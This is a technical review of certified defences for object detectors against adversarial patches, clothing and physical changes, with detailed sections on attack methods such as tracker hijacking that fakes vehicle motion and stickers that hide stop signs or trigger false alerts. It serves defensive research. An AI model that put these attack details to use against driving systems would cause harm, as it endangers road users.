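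The comparison also included two certified defences. With one patch per image, YOLOv3 reached an AP of 69% with ObjectSeeker, one of the certified defences, and 87% with NutNet, which is uncertified. With two patches, the figures were 69% and 84%. These results do not show that NutNet is safer, because Zheng and colleagues found in separate tests that attacks adapted to the defence could bypass many of the uncertified ones. NutNet was easier to attack in this way than DIFFender, which had scored much lower in the main comparison.

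### Training on patches and faint changes together

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, try to defend against both stickers and patterned clothing with one training method. Although clothing can cover most of a person, training on larger patches made the detector less robust to both kinds of attack. As the width of the training patch on a square box rose from 40% to 80% of the box's width, AP fell from 78% to 63% under an ordinary patch attack and from 51% to 25% under a clothing attack. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

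PBCAT instead changes every pixel value by up to 4/255 and makes stronger changes within a patch on about half of the objects. The patch's side is √2/5 of the diagonal of the object's box. The patch therefore covers 16% of a square box, but 27% of a box three times as tall as it is wide, where it spans nearly the full width. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and makes the stronger changes only in the half that affect the detector's loss most. Values in those squares change by at most 64/255, so the set of perturbations allowed in training is smaller than the set of patches with unrestricted content.

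The tests used unrestricted patches on photographs and two kinds of adversarial clothing on a simulated person, with attacks adapted to each defence. Faster R-CNN's AP, in per cent, was as follows:

| Training | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint global changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
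| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(A second table in the paper gives 63.3% instead of 60.2%.)

Training on square patches alone did not make the detector more robust, even against patches. Training on faint changes across the whole image helped against all three attacks, so a perturbation set can be useful for training even if it doesn't describe a physical attack. Adding square patches to the faint changes helped against patch attacks but seems to have made the detector less robust to clothing attacks, so much of PBCAT's advantage against clothing attacks comes from choosing which parts of the patch to change.

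The ten defences that did not use adversarial training all scored 6% or less against both kinds of clothing. NAPGuard scored 2.2% and 0.4%, although it was one of the best defences in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, where it reached 68% against patches made with the AdvTexture method. The two tests differ in more than one way, but a pattern that covers a whole outfit and adapts to the defence is clearly a far stronger attack than a patch that does neither.

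PBCAT's results also depend on the detector. DN-DETR, a transformer model, reached 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture. PBCAT provides no certificate for any of these attacks.

### Changes with only a few parameters

Many ordinary changes have a short description. One number specifies how much brighter an image becomes, and six specify how a camera moves: three for its position and three for its direction. If T(x, p) is the image after a change with parameters p, and S contains the permitted parameters, the perturbation set is

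> A(x) = { T(x, p) : p in S }.

Such a set has few dimensions but extends far from the original image. Brightening every value of a 1000 by 600 colour image by a fifth of the full range is an ℓ2 change of about 268, while the certified radius in the earlier smoothing example was 0.64. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include this change would also contain images of different scenes.

When an object or the camera moves, the correct boxes move too, so a guarantee must compare each output with the right answer for the changed scene. Real camera motion also reveals surfaces that the original photograph does not show, so defining T requires a simulator or a model of the scene.

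*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors for two physical changes to the car ahead: a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and a distance from 10 to 15 metres. The detectors use a camera, a LiDAR (a laser scanner that records the scene as points in space), or both. The adversary chooses one angle or one distance, which changes the image and the points together.

The proof first adds random noise to both inputs and takes the median of each output, such as the detector's confidence. It then divides the range of angles or distances into small steps. If M is the largest gap between a possible input and the nearest one on the grid, measured separately for the image (Mₓ) and the points (Mₚ), and σ is the noise level for each, the median for every input in the range is at least the lowest value on the grid of percentile

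> q = Φ( −√( Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ² ) ).

If the square root is 0.5, for example, q is 31%, and the car is certifiably detected if at least 69% of the noisy copies at each grid point give a confidence above the 0.8 threshold. The same method bounds each coordinate of the box, and Huang and colleagues use these bounds to calculate the lowest possible IoU in three dimensions.

Computing M requires assuming that, within a small enough step, no intermediate angle or distance changes the inputs more than the ends of the step do. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption in experiments but did not prove it, so the certificates depend on it. The certificates also have a confidence level of 95%.

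The tests used 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change, with images of only 64 by 87 pixels. Every detector found the car and placed its box accurately in all the unaltered scenes. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a certificate of detection and with a certificate that IoU stays above 0.5:

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation: detected | Rotation: IoU | Distance: detected | Distance: IoU |
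|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0.0 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Using both camera and lidar did not guarantee robustness. FocalsConv always detected the rotated car, but attacks could make its box inaccurate in every scene. Some other certified rates were zero because the proof is conservative. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, MonoCon's boxes remained accurate under attack in 82% of scenes, yet no scene had an IoU certificate.

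The method also needs much more computation when several parameters change at once. Rotation alone takes 600 steps of 0.1 degrees with 1,000 noisy copies each, or 600,000 detector runs per scene. A second parameter divided as finely would raise this to 360 million runs, and camera motion has six parameters.

### Setting the limit by human recognition

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments with people to determine how much blur, frost and similar changes a detector should tolerate. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways: colour shifts, contrast, blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and noise.

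The same setting can affect images very differently. Brightening, for example, helps in a dark image and hurts in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure visible change with VIF, an existing score of how much visual information an altered image retains, where 1 means no loss. Their measure is 1 − VIF, or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. From the experiments, they estimate the largest change that leaves human performance unaffected. For frost, a vision system should be as accurate as before up to a change of 0.84 and should keep its original predictions as consistently as people do up to 0.91.

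This ties the limit to the right answer more closely than an arbitrary ε does. But the requirement applies to performance over many images, so a system can meet it and still fail on some of them. It is a testing standard and provides no certificate. VIF also suits only changes that act locally like signal loss plus noise, which excludes rotations and, most likely, patches.

Hu and colleagues also defined the requirement for detection and segmentation, but tested it only on image classifiers. Detection may need stricter limits, because frost that leaves a large car easy to recognise could hide a pedestrian in the same image. One score for the whole image would not distinguish these two effects.

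### Comparing the sets

A useful perturbation set should contain attacks or changes that occur, exclude those that alter the right answer, and allow a proof. The sets compare as follows:

| Set | Changes it contains | Can the right answer change? | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | Tampering with the image file | Yes, for faint objects | Yes, but smoothing covers only tiny changes in large images |
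| Patch limited by share of image | Stickers and posters | Yes, for small objects | Yes |
| Patch limited by share of object | Stickers on the object | Sometimes, as with a digit on a sign | Possible with the same methods |
| Patch plus faint global changes | Stickers and file tampering together | Yes, as for either change alone | None from PBCAT |
| Rotation or distance | Ordinary traffic | Yes, but predictably, as the box moves | Yes, for one parameter and under an assumption |
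| Changes people tolerate | Weather, blur and poor light | Rarely, for objects like those tested | None, only tests |

Of these options, a patch whose size is limited relative to the object is the best starting point for physical attacks on a detector. The threat model must also exclude any object whose identity the patch could hide or change. ObjectSeeker's certification already examines one object at a time, so the permitted patch size could depend on the object. This set does not cover clothing and overlays, and enlarging the patch to include them would again allow the attacker to cover the object completely.

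Certificates for separate sets of perturbations do not cover combinations of those perturbations. A detector may have one certificate for a sticker on a car seen from behind and another for the same car turned by 20 degrees, but neither covers the turned car with the sticker on it.

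## What a guarantee for a detector should promise

A guarantee needs both a perturbation set and a property P that specifies which changes to a detector's output count as failures. For example, P must specify whether the box around a pedestrian may shrink to cover only the legs or change its label to "cyclist".

### Five choices

Most certified defences for detectors promise only that the detector will not miss objects. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first certified defence of detectors against patches. Xiang and Mittal argue that hiding is the most basic attack, because a detector cannot label an object it has not found. To deal with false boxes, they suggest running a robust classifier on the contents of each box and deleting the boxes it labels as background, but they offer no proof for this step. A false box drawn tightly around the patch may also survive it, which they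 accept because a patch has no true label. But a false pedestrian box around a sticker could still make a car brake. Ruling out such boxes would take a separate guarantee, such as a lower bound on precision.

A guarantee can cover single objects or the whole image. Certified recall counts objects one at a time. If every object in an image has a certificate against the same perturbation set, the detector finds all of them under any perturbation in that set. Such images may be rare. If 60% of objects had certificates, independently of each other, only about 3% of images with seven objects would have all seven certified. Far-patches are defined relative to each object, so far-patch certificates for two cars guarantee that the detector finds both only when the patch is far from both.

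A guarantee must also specify what the detector's output should agree with. On a test set, this can be the labelled boxes. In use there are no labels, so a guarantee can promise only that the attack has not changed what the detector would have reported for the unaltered scene. If the detector would have missed a pedestrian without the attack, missing them under attack does not violate the guarantee.

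DetectorGuard does not protect the class label, but ObjectSeeker can, with a modest drop in certified recall. With YOLOR as the underlying detector, requiring the right label lowered ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC from 61.9% to 58.9% against far-patches and from 21.5% to 18.0% against over-patches. Xiang and Mittal argue that a self-driving car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop. That argument doesn't apply to a speed limit sign, because the car needs the right label to know the limit.

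Finally, a guarantee may allow the defence to raise an alert instead of making a prediction. DetectorGuard guarantees that it will either detect part of the object or raise an alert, which suits a car whose driver can take over. In tests by Xiang and colleagues with YOLOR, it raised a false alert on 5.2% of VOC images and 0.2% of KITTI's driving images. At ten frames per second, 0.2% means one false alert every 50 seconds on average. An attacker could also use a sticker to trigger alerts. This would not break the guarantee, but it might immobilise a driverless vehicle.

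### How much of the object a box must cover

ObjectSeeker measures success by intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true box that the predicted box covers:

> IoA = area of overlap / area of the true box.

If the class labels differ, the IoA is zero. The guarantee requires at least one predicted box with an IoA above a threshold T. Unlike IoU, IoA does not penalise a prediction that is too large. For a true box of 100 by 100 pixels in a 1000 by 600 image, the two measures compare as follows:

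| Predicted box | IoA | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the true box | 1 | 1 |
| Left half of the true box | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 by 10 pixels in one corner of it | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 200 by 200 pixels around it | 1 | 0.25 |
| The whole image | 1 | 0.02 |

Xiang and colleagues set T to 0 in their main results, to allow a fair comparison with DetectorGuard. Even the tiny box in the corner then counts as a detection. This is much looser than the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 for clean images. As a result, ObjectSeeker certified 82.3% of the objects in KITTI against far-patches, although they had set it to find only 80% of them on clean images. It must therefore have certified some objects whose clean boxes were too inaccurate to count as detections.

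A higher T makes certificates much rarer, especially against over-patches. This is ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC with YOLOR, in per cent:

| Patch position | T = 0 | Average over all T |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 58.9 | 34.5 |
| Close | 46.7 | 25.7 |
| Over | 18.0 | 4.35 |

Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 may be enough for counting objects or recognising traffic signs, but that a robot moving between large obstacles may need a higher T.

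ObjectSeeker also has a version that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, though only against far-patches. On VOC, it certified 48.3% of objects with YOLOR and 34.9% with a Swin Transformer detector. Under the IoA guarantee with T = 0, the Swin detector was ahead, with 68.0% to YOLOR's 58.9%, so the choice of guarantee can change which detector ranks higher.

### The box that covers everything

Xiang and colleagues sort guarantees against hiding by whether the defence may raise an alert and by how they measure the box. When they published ObjectSeeker, the known defences fell into this scheme as follows:

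| | Alert allowed | Prediction always required |
|---|---|---|
| IoA | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
| IoU | None | ObjectSeeker's second version, for far-patches |

They also point out a loophole in the IoA row. A box that covers the whole image has an IoA of 1 with every object of its class. Any defence that raises alerts can therefore avoid them by outputting one whole-image box for every class instead. The IoA guarantee still holds, but the output is useless. On COCO, it consists of 80 boxes that label the whole scene as a person, a bus, a zebra and every other class.

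Xiang and colleagues reply that an IoA guarantee is still hard to combine with good performance on clean images. A defence does not know in advance which images contain a patch, so if it always reported huge boxes, its AP on clean images would collapse. This is a fair argument for ObjectSeeker, which lost only about one point of AP. However, the IoA certificate itself places no limit on the size of the boxes in an attacked image.

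An IoU guarantee closes this loophole, because a whole-image box has an IoU of at least 0.5 only with an object that fills at least half the image. Xiang and colleagues call an IoU guarantee without alerts the ultimate objective for defences against hiding. But a detector could satisfy an IoU guarantee by reporting boxes of every size at every position, since one of them would always fit each object. A guarantee therefore also has to limit the number of false boxes.

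### Patches on the object

An IoU guarantee is much harder to give when the patch may lie on the object. ObjectSeeker runs an ordinary detector on many copies of the image, each blanked out on one side of a straight line. If the patch is far from a car, some copy removes the patch and leaves the whole car visible, so the detector can place its box accurately. If the patch is at the centre of the car, every copy that removes the patch also removes at least half of the car. A box fitted to the visible part then has an IoU below 0.5, however small the patch is.

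Duplicates also cause a problem because one copy may produce a box for the front of the car and another a box for the back. The boxes don't overlap, so a rule based on IoU cannot group them as one object.

Part of the difficulty comes from ObjectSeeker's method, since a mask that fitted the patch more closely would leave more of the car visible, but no defence can avoid all of it. Suppose a patch covers the last 40 pixels of a car 100 pixels long. In another image, identical outside the patch, the car is only 60 pixels long and ends where the patch begins. The attacker can make the two images the same by using the same patch in both, so the detector must give the same output for both. The best compromise is a box about 77 pixels long, which has an IoU of 0.77 with each car. A defence could therefore guarantee an IoU of 0.5 for both images, but not 0.8.

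Xiang and Mittal argue that detecting part of the object is enough, because the patch may leave only a small part recognisable and a self-driving car that detects part of a pedestrian can make the right decision. This is convincing if the car brakes for anything in the lane, but less so if it steers around obstacles, because it then needs to know where the pedestrian ends.

### A box that contains the pedestrian

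A program that plans a car's path may treat everything outside the predicted boxes as free space. Cheng, Schuster and Burton therefore call a pedestrian detection safe only if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one (*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, 2021). By this standard, a higher IoU is not always safer. If the labelled box is 40 by 100 pixels, a 36 by 90 prediction inside it has an IoU of 0.81 but leaves part of the person uncovered. An 80 by 120 prediction that strictly contains the labelled box has an IoU of only 0.42 but is safe, as long as the planner never enters a predicted box.

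Requiring containment means requiring an IoA of 1, which a box covering the whole image still satisfies. A car that treated such boxes as obstacles would avoid collisions but never move. A useful requirement would also have to limit the size of the box.

To achieve containment, Cheng and colleagues measure how much each predicted box in the training data would have to grow to contain its label, then enlarge every box the detector predicts in use by the largest factors found. In their example, these are 1.9 for the width and 1.2 for the height. They also translated the safety argument into formal logic and checked it with a theorem prover. The proof succeeded only after they added the premise that the labels contain the pedestrians. The proof also assumes that the detector behaves in use as it did on the training data, an assumption an attacker will try to break.

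Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, derive the enlargement from the worst case instead. If the IoU between the predicted and true boxes is at least α, then multiplying the predicted box's width and height by

> k = (2 − α) / α

around its centre always makes it contain the true box. The hardest case is a prediction that has the full height of the true box, touches one of its sides and covers only a share α of its width. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that the true box runs from pixel 0 to 100 while the prediction runs from 0 to 50. The centre of the prediction is at 25, and the far edge of the true box is 75 pixels away. The enlarged box must extend 75 pixels to either side of the centre, so its width has to grow from 50 to 150, which is a factor of 3. No smaller factor works for every case.

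At an IoU of 0.8 the factor falls to 1.5, and at 0.9 to 1.22. A factor of 3 makes every box cover nine times its original area, including boxes that were already perfect. On a narrow street, the planner might find no free path.

A safety margin in the planner reduces the factor by which a box must be widened. If the planner keeps a distance X on each side of a box of width W, the required factor falls from k to k − 2X/W. For a box two metres wide and a margin of half a metre, a factor of 3 falls to 2.5. The reduction is smaller for wider objects, so the calculation must assume a maximum object width.

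The proof by Schuster and colleagues uses the IoU bound only to show that the prediction covers at least a share α of the true box. This share is the IoA, so the same formula turns an IoA guarantee into containment. The factor is 9 at T = 0.2 and grows without limit as T approaches 0. Enlarging the box therefore cannot turn DetectorGuard's guarantee of detecting some part of the object into containment. But ObjectSeeker guarantees a minimum IoU, so if it tripled all its boxes, each of the 48.3% of VOC objects with an IoU certificate would lie inside one of them under any far-patch attack in the threat model.

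The right promise depends on what the rest of the system does with the boxes:

| Use | What matters most |
|---|---|
| Counting cars | One box of the right class per car, and few false ones |
| Reading speed limits | The right label, with roughly the right position |
| Emergency braking | Some part of the person in the right place, and few phantoms |
| Steering around people | A box that contains the person and is not much larger |

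### Why a tracker changes the attack

These promises all concern a single image, but a car's tracker combines detections from many frames and tolerates occasional errors, which changes what an attacker has to do. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied a common design that starts a track only after the detector has found the object in several frames in a row and deletes the track only after a longer run of misses. At 30 frames per second, the recommended settings are 6 frames to start a track and 60 to delete it.

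To erase a stop sign that the system already tracks, an attacker must therefore hide it in every frame for two seconds. If success in each frame were independent, an attack that worked in 98% of frames would succeed in 60 consecutive frames only 30% of the time. This tracker needs only one matching detection in every 60 frames to keep a track alive, so a guarantee for every image is stronger than necessary for that purpose.

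New objects are easier to suppress. If an attack hides an object in half of the frames, the detector has a 1 in 64 chance of finding it in every frame of a given six-frame run.

Jia and colleagues also found an attack that exploits the tracker. It removes the true box for one or more frames and puts a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches this box to the existing track and estimates that the object is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the track has drifted too far for the real object to match it. The false track can then persist for two seconds, and the real object stays untracked for 0.2 seconds. A parked car can seem to pull out, causing an emergency stop, or a car ahead can seem to leave the lane.

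The team tested the attack on 20 video clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. It needed two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object. The method computed a new patch for each attacked frame. A printed sticker cannot change between frames, so a physical version would probably be harder.

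An IoU guarantee of 0.5 in every frame might not prevent this attack, because it allows a box to shift sideways by a third of its width. An IoA guarantee with T = 0 allows almost any shift that leaves some overlap. A few badly placed boxes can harm a tracker more than many missing ones.

### From missed detections to missed stops

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from detectors make a car drive past them. They printed five attacked signs at full size and filmed them from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres. They measured how often the targeted detectors missed each sign in each distance range, then dropped detections at those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a speed controller. They ran each attack ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per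 hour. The car stopped correctly in every run, even though the detectors' average miss rate was as high as 71.2%.

The attacks failed at distances where the car still had room to brake. At 30 miles per hour it needed about 15 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres from one of the signs, YOLOv3 still detected that sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had picked it up in time.

The figure of 71.2% is also misleading on its own. It is YOLOv2's miss rate averaged over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres YOLOv2 could not find the unaltered sign either. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged in the same way, was 66%, so the attack added only about five points.

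Such attacks can still be dangerous. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them around realistic sign sizes and the car's braking distance, the rate of missed stops rose by about 70 percentage points. The simulation may also have understated the risk, because it dropped each detection at random. A real patch that works from one angle is likely to work for several frames in a row, which is harder for a tracker to handle.

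*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that existing attacks could succeed 100% of the time against certain functions of certain commercial systems. But they did not work well against others, and overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that these systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory, which the study calls spatial memorization. The study therefore proposes new measures of attack success that account for this memory.

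Memory of this kind should make it harder to hide a sign, because once the system has detected the sign it remembers it, so an attacker has to prevent detection throughout the approach. It may also make fabrication easier, since a single false detection might be enough. Certified defences have concentrated on hiding and mostly leave out fabrication.

For a stop sign, a useful guarantee is that the detector finds the sign in enough frames before the car reaches its braking distance. In the driving simulation used to test AdROD, three frames were enough. Certificates for single images can together provide this guarantee if each covers the patch as it appears in that frame. ObjectSeeker certifies large objects more often than small ones, so certificates should become more common as the car approaches, but any that come after the braking point are too late. A pedestrian who steps out from behind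 a van may be visible for only a few frames before the car has to brake, so a guarantee for each individual image is close to what is needed.

### Images that someone may already have altered

Certified recall is measured on labelled test images, and each certificate starts from a clean image. In deployment, a camera image may already contain a patch, and there is no clean original to compare it with. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for image classifiers.

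Suppose an attacker made the received image y from a clean image x by adding one patch. Then x lies in A(y), because changing the same region back restores it. If the model gives the same label to every image in A(y), it must give y and x the same label. Proving that the labels agree across A(y) is harder than proving the usual certificate for x, because A(y) includes images that differ from x by two patches, the attacker's and one somewhere else.

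Earlier defences that mask parts of the image cannot give this proof when an attack has changed the underlying model's label. They certify an image only if its label stays the same wherever they place two masks. If a patch has changed the label, a mask covering the patch changes it back, so the labels disagree. PatchCURE, one of these defences, recovered the right label for 67.6% of patched ImageNet images in one test but certified none of those on which the attack had worked.

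When the labels disagree, MRCert looks for a mask that, once applied, stops further masks from changing the label, a sign that it covers the patch. Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on patched versions of 500 ImageNet images. Among the images on which the attack had worked, it certified the right label for 35.1% with a 16×16-pixel patch, about 0.5% of the image, and 24.8% with a 32×32-pixel patch.

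MRCert loses little accuracy on clean images but gives fewer ordinary certificates. With the smaller patch, its certified accuracy on clean images was 57.8%, against 63.5% for PatchCURE. For 38.7% of clean images, MRCert could guarantee in advance that the image and every patched version of it would receive the right label and a certificate. These guarantees assume that the received image contains at most one patch, no larger than the stated size. A certificate issued in use guarantees only that the label matches the one the model would have given the clean image, and that label may be wrong.

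ObjectSeeker's certification procedure needs the true box, so it can run only on labelled images. In use, ObjectSeeker returns boxes without marking which of them have a guarantee, so a planner cannot treat certified boxes differently from the rest. Certified recall measures only how often objects in the test set had a guarantee.

### Joint and separate limits

A guarantee can limit each part of the output separately or all of them together. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, compare the two approaches on a network that marks 23 points on a parked aircraft. Another program uses the points to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. This result must stay accurate, whatever happens to any single point.

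Suppose only the distance between the two wingtips matters, and it may change by at most 4 pixels. Separate limits can let each point move by only 2 pixels, because the points might move in opposite directions. An attack that shifts both points 5 pixels to the right breaks both limits, even though the distance stays the same. A joint limit on the difference between the two shifts would accept this output.

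Luo and Liu write the requirement as a set of linear inequalities on all 46 coordinates. A solver then searches for a possible output that violates at least one of them, and if it proves that there is none, the image has a certificate. The full tolerance was 10 degrees of rotation about each axis and an error in position of 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. The table gives the percentage of cases certified when a person, vehicle or other object appeared in the image without overlapping the aircraft. The last column gives the share that passed a test on 100 random images from the perturbation set:

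| Tolerance | Joint limit | Separate limits | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 97–99.5 | 47.5–53 | 100 |
| Half | 98–100 | 0 | 100 |
| One fifth | 62–72 | 0 | 98–100 |
| One tenth | 5–10 | 0 | 89–91 |

At half the tolerance, changing the specification raises the share of certified images from none to almost all. At one tenth, even the joint method certifies few images, because it has to overestimate the range of outputs the network can produce.

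The perturbation set was small, containing only blends of the original image with one to four copies that each had one object pasted in. The network's input images were only 64 by 64 pixels. When the pasted objects overlapped the aircraft, the share certified jointly at full tolerance fell from 95.4% with one copy to 51.6% with four.

Boxes raise the same issue, because IoU depends on all four coordinates together. Suppose an attack can only slide a 100-pixel-wide box sideways by up to 30 pixels, so its IoU with the true box stays at about 0.54 or higher. A proof that bounds the left and right edges separately, by 30 pixels each, must also allow for both edges moving inwards. That would leave a box 40 pixels wide with an IoU of 0.4, so the proof can't guarantee an IoU of 0.5, even though no attack can push it that low. COMMIT bounds each coordinate separately, which may be one reason it gave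 MonoCon's boxes no IoU certificates even where they stayed accurate under attack.

A joint guarantee can also cover several objects. Suppose one patch can hide either of two pedestrians standing side by side, but never both at once. Neither pedestrian can be certified individually, so certified recall for this image is zero. But the detector always finds at least one of them, which may be enough for an emergency braking system.

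## How detector guarantees are computed and what they achieve

Researchers have proved guarantees for detectors in three main ways. Median smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and measures how much the boxes vary. Masking hides a different part of the image in each copy, so that some copies contain none of the attacker's patch. Bound propagation uses arithmetic to follow a whole set of changed images through the network's layers. Each method suits a different perturbation set and gives a different guarantee about the boxes.

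### From a list of boxes to fixed slots

Randomized smoothing gives an image the label that most of its noisy copies receive. This vote doesn't work for a detector, which almost never outputs exactly the same boxes for two noisy copies and may list them in a different order. Chiang and colleagues therefore convert the list of boxes into a fixed set of slots. Each slot holds the four coordinates and the label of one box, and the method certifies each of these five numbers separately. It treats the detector, including NMS, as a black box and needs no retraining.

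Each slot should describe the same object in as many noisy copies as possible. The conversion first bins the boxes by class and by which cell of a three-by-three grid contains their centre. It then sorts the boxes within each bin by position and fills unused slots with infinity.

Suppose two cars fall into the same bin, and the detector misses the left one in 10% of the noisy copies. In those copies, the right car moves into the first slot, and the second slot is empty and takes an infinite value. The first slot therefore describes different cars in different copies. At the settings used in the paper, neither car gets a certificate, even though the detector found the right car in every copy. A dog that appears in only some copies does not affect the cars' slots, because it has its own bin.

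With YOLOv3 on COCO, using both kinds of bins raised certified AP from 1.2% to 4.2%. A network that removes most of the noise before detection had a larger effect, since certified AP was only 0.4% without it.

### The percentile bound

The smoothed detector outputs the median of each number over all the noisy copies, and an attacker can't move this median far. Checking whether the right edge of a box lies to the left of some position y is a yes-or-no classification, so the earlier result for smoothed classifiers limits how much an attacker can change the share of copies in which the edge is left of y. If that share is high enough, it will still be more than half after the attack, and the median will stay to the left of y.

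For an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε and noise of standard deviation σ, the median stays between the values that the unattacked copies give at the percentiles

> Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44 and the two percentiles are the 7.5th and 92.5th. If the middle 85% of the copies place the edge between pixels 195 and 221, no permitted attack can move the median outside that range. With only 2,000 copies, the program allows for sampling error by using values slightly further out, at roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles.

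The mean would give a much weaker guarantee, because its bound depends on the full range of values the edge could take. In an image 416 pixels wide, an edge with a mean position of 208 could move anywhere between pixels 31 and 385 under the same attack, however closely the copies agree. The bound is this loose because a few outlying boxes can shift a mean a long way, though they barely affect a median.

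### The worst of 16 boxes

The method now has a lowest and a highest possible value for each of the four coordinates. IoU falls as an edge moves away from its true position, so the worst box has every edge at one end of its range. With two ends for each of four edges, there are 16 candidate boxes. The method computes the IoU of each with the true box and keeps the lowest.

If a predicted box of 100 by 100 pixels matches the true box exactly and each edge may move up to 10 pixels either way, the worst possible box has all four edges pulled inwards. It measures 80 by 80 pixels and has an IoU of 0.64, so it passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If each edge may move 15 pixels, the worst possible box measures 70 by 70 pixels and its IoU is 0.49, so the certificate fails. For a box of 20 by 20 pixels, the certificate holds only if each edge moves by just under three pixels or less.

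The label is certified only if its lowest and highest values are the same. If the highest value in a slot is infinite, the attacker may be able to make the box disappear. To rule this out, the slot must contain a box in at least 92.5% of the noisy copies, or about 95% after allowing for sampling.

### Certified precision

Chiang and colleagues also bound the number of false boxes, which most certified defences do not. They call a detection certifiably correct if its worst-case IoU exceeds 0.5 and its label cannot change. Certified recall is the number of such detections divided by the number of true objects. Certified precision divides the same number by the largest number of boxes that the detector could report under any permitted attack. The program finds this maximum by counting every slot that an attack might fill. A slot that contains a box in only 10% of the noisy copies lowers certified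 precision without adding to certified recall.

They measured both on 500 COCO images, with an objectness threshold of 0.8. The last column follows from the other two:

| ℓ2 limit | Certified precision | Certified recall | Most boxes per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.3% | 16.1% | 18 |
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% | 26 |
| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% | 43 |

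The first row gives ordinary precision and recall. Certified precision falls faster than recall because a stronger attacker can both remove correct boxes and add false ones. At a limit of 0.36, the proof allows an attack to nearly double the number of boxes the detector reports, but no more. The table therefore includes a weak guarantee against fabricated boxes.

### What median smoothing achieves

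Without an attack, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's AP on the 5,000 COCO test images from 48.7% to 31.9%. Its certified AP, which combines certified precision and recall at five objectness thresholds, was 4.2%. The two-stage detectors Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN had slightly higher AP than YOLOv3 before smoothing and nearly the same AP after it, but their certified AP was only 1.7% and 1.5%.

The 4.2% is certified AP. Certified recall, the share of objects with a certificate, was 11% at the strictest objectness threshold and about 15% at the two loosest. Certified AP is much lower because precision at those thresholds was between 30% and 10%, and because no threshold certified the remaining 85% of the objects.

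The permitted changes are tiny. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 values, so an ℓ2 change of 0.36 spread evenly over them moves each by

> 0.36 / √519,168 = 0.0005,

or about 0.13/255. The customary ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 is more than 60 times as large. An attacker who concentrates the change could instead move 44 pixels by eight steps in each colour, which is still far less than a sticker does.

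The smoothed detector may be more robust than its certificates guarantee. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it with the DAG method, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they concluded that the bound is probably loose. But the attack was weak, with 20 steps and only five noisy samples to estimate each gradient. A better attack might lower recall further, which would narrow the gap between measured and certified recall.

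Smoothing is also slow because it runs the detector 2,000 times on every image. If one run takes 50 milliseconds, an image takes 100 seconds. Each bound in the certificate holds with 99.999% confidence, but an image with ten boxes needs about a hundred bounds, so the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 0.1%.

### Half-image masks

Xiang and colleagues' ObjectSeeker uses masking, which avoids both the noise and the small ℓ2 limit. If the blank area in a masked copy of the image covers the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence the detector's output for that copy.

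ObjectSeeker requires no information about the patch's location or size. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal evenly spaced lines across the image and blanks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked copies. The detector runs on each copy and on the original image. Any line that misses the patch produces one copy in which the patch is fully blanked out.

In an image 416 pixels wide, the vertical lines are 14 pixels apart. Suppose a car spans pixels 100 to 300 and a patch 42 pixels wide covers its left end, up to pixel 142. The nearest line to the right of the patch is at pixel 154, so one masked copy hides the patch and still shows 73% of the car. If the patch is in the middle of the car, no copy made with a vertical line can hide the patch and show more than 38% of the car, so the detector might not recognise the car.

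### Removing duplicates safely

The detector produces dozens of boxes for an ordinary car, one for nearly every masked copy that shows enough of it. Reporting all of them would sharply lower precision. ObjectSeeker compares each box from a masked copy with the boxes from the original image and deletes it if one of them covers more than a fraction τ = 0.6 of its area. It then groups the remaining boxes that largely contain one another and merges each group into one larger box.

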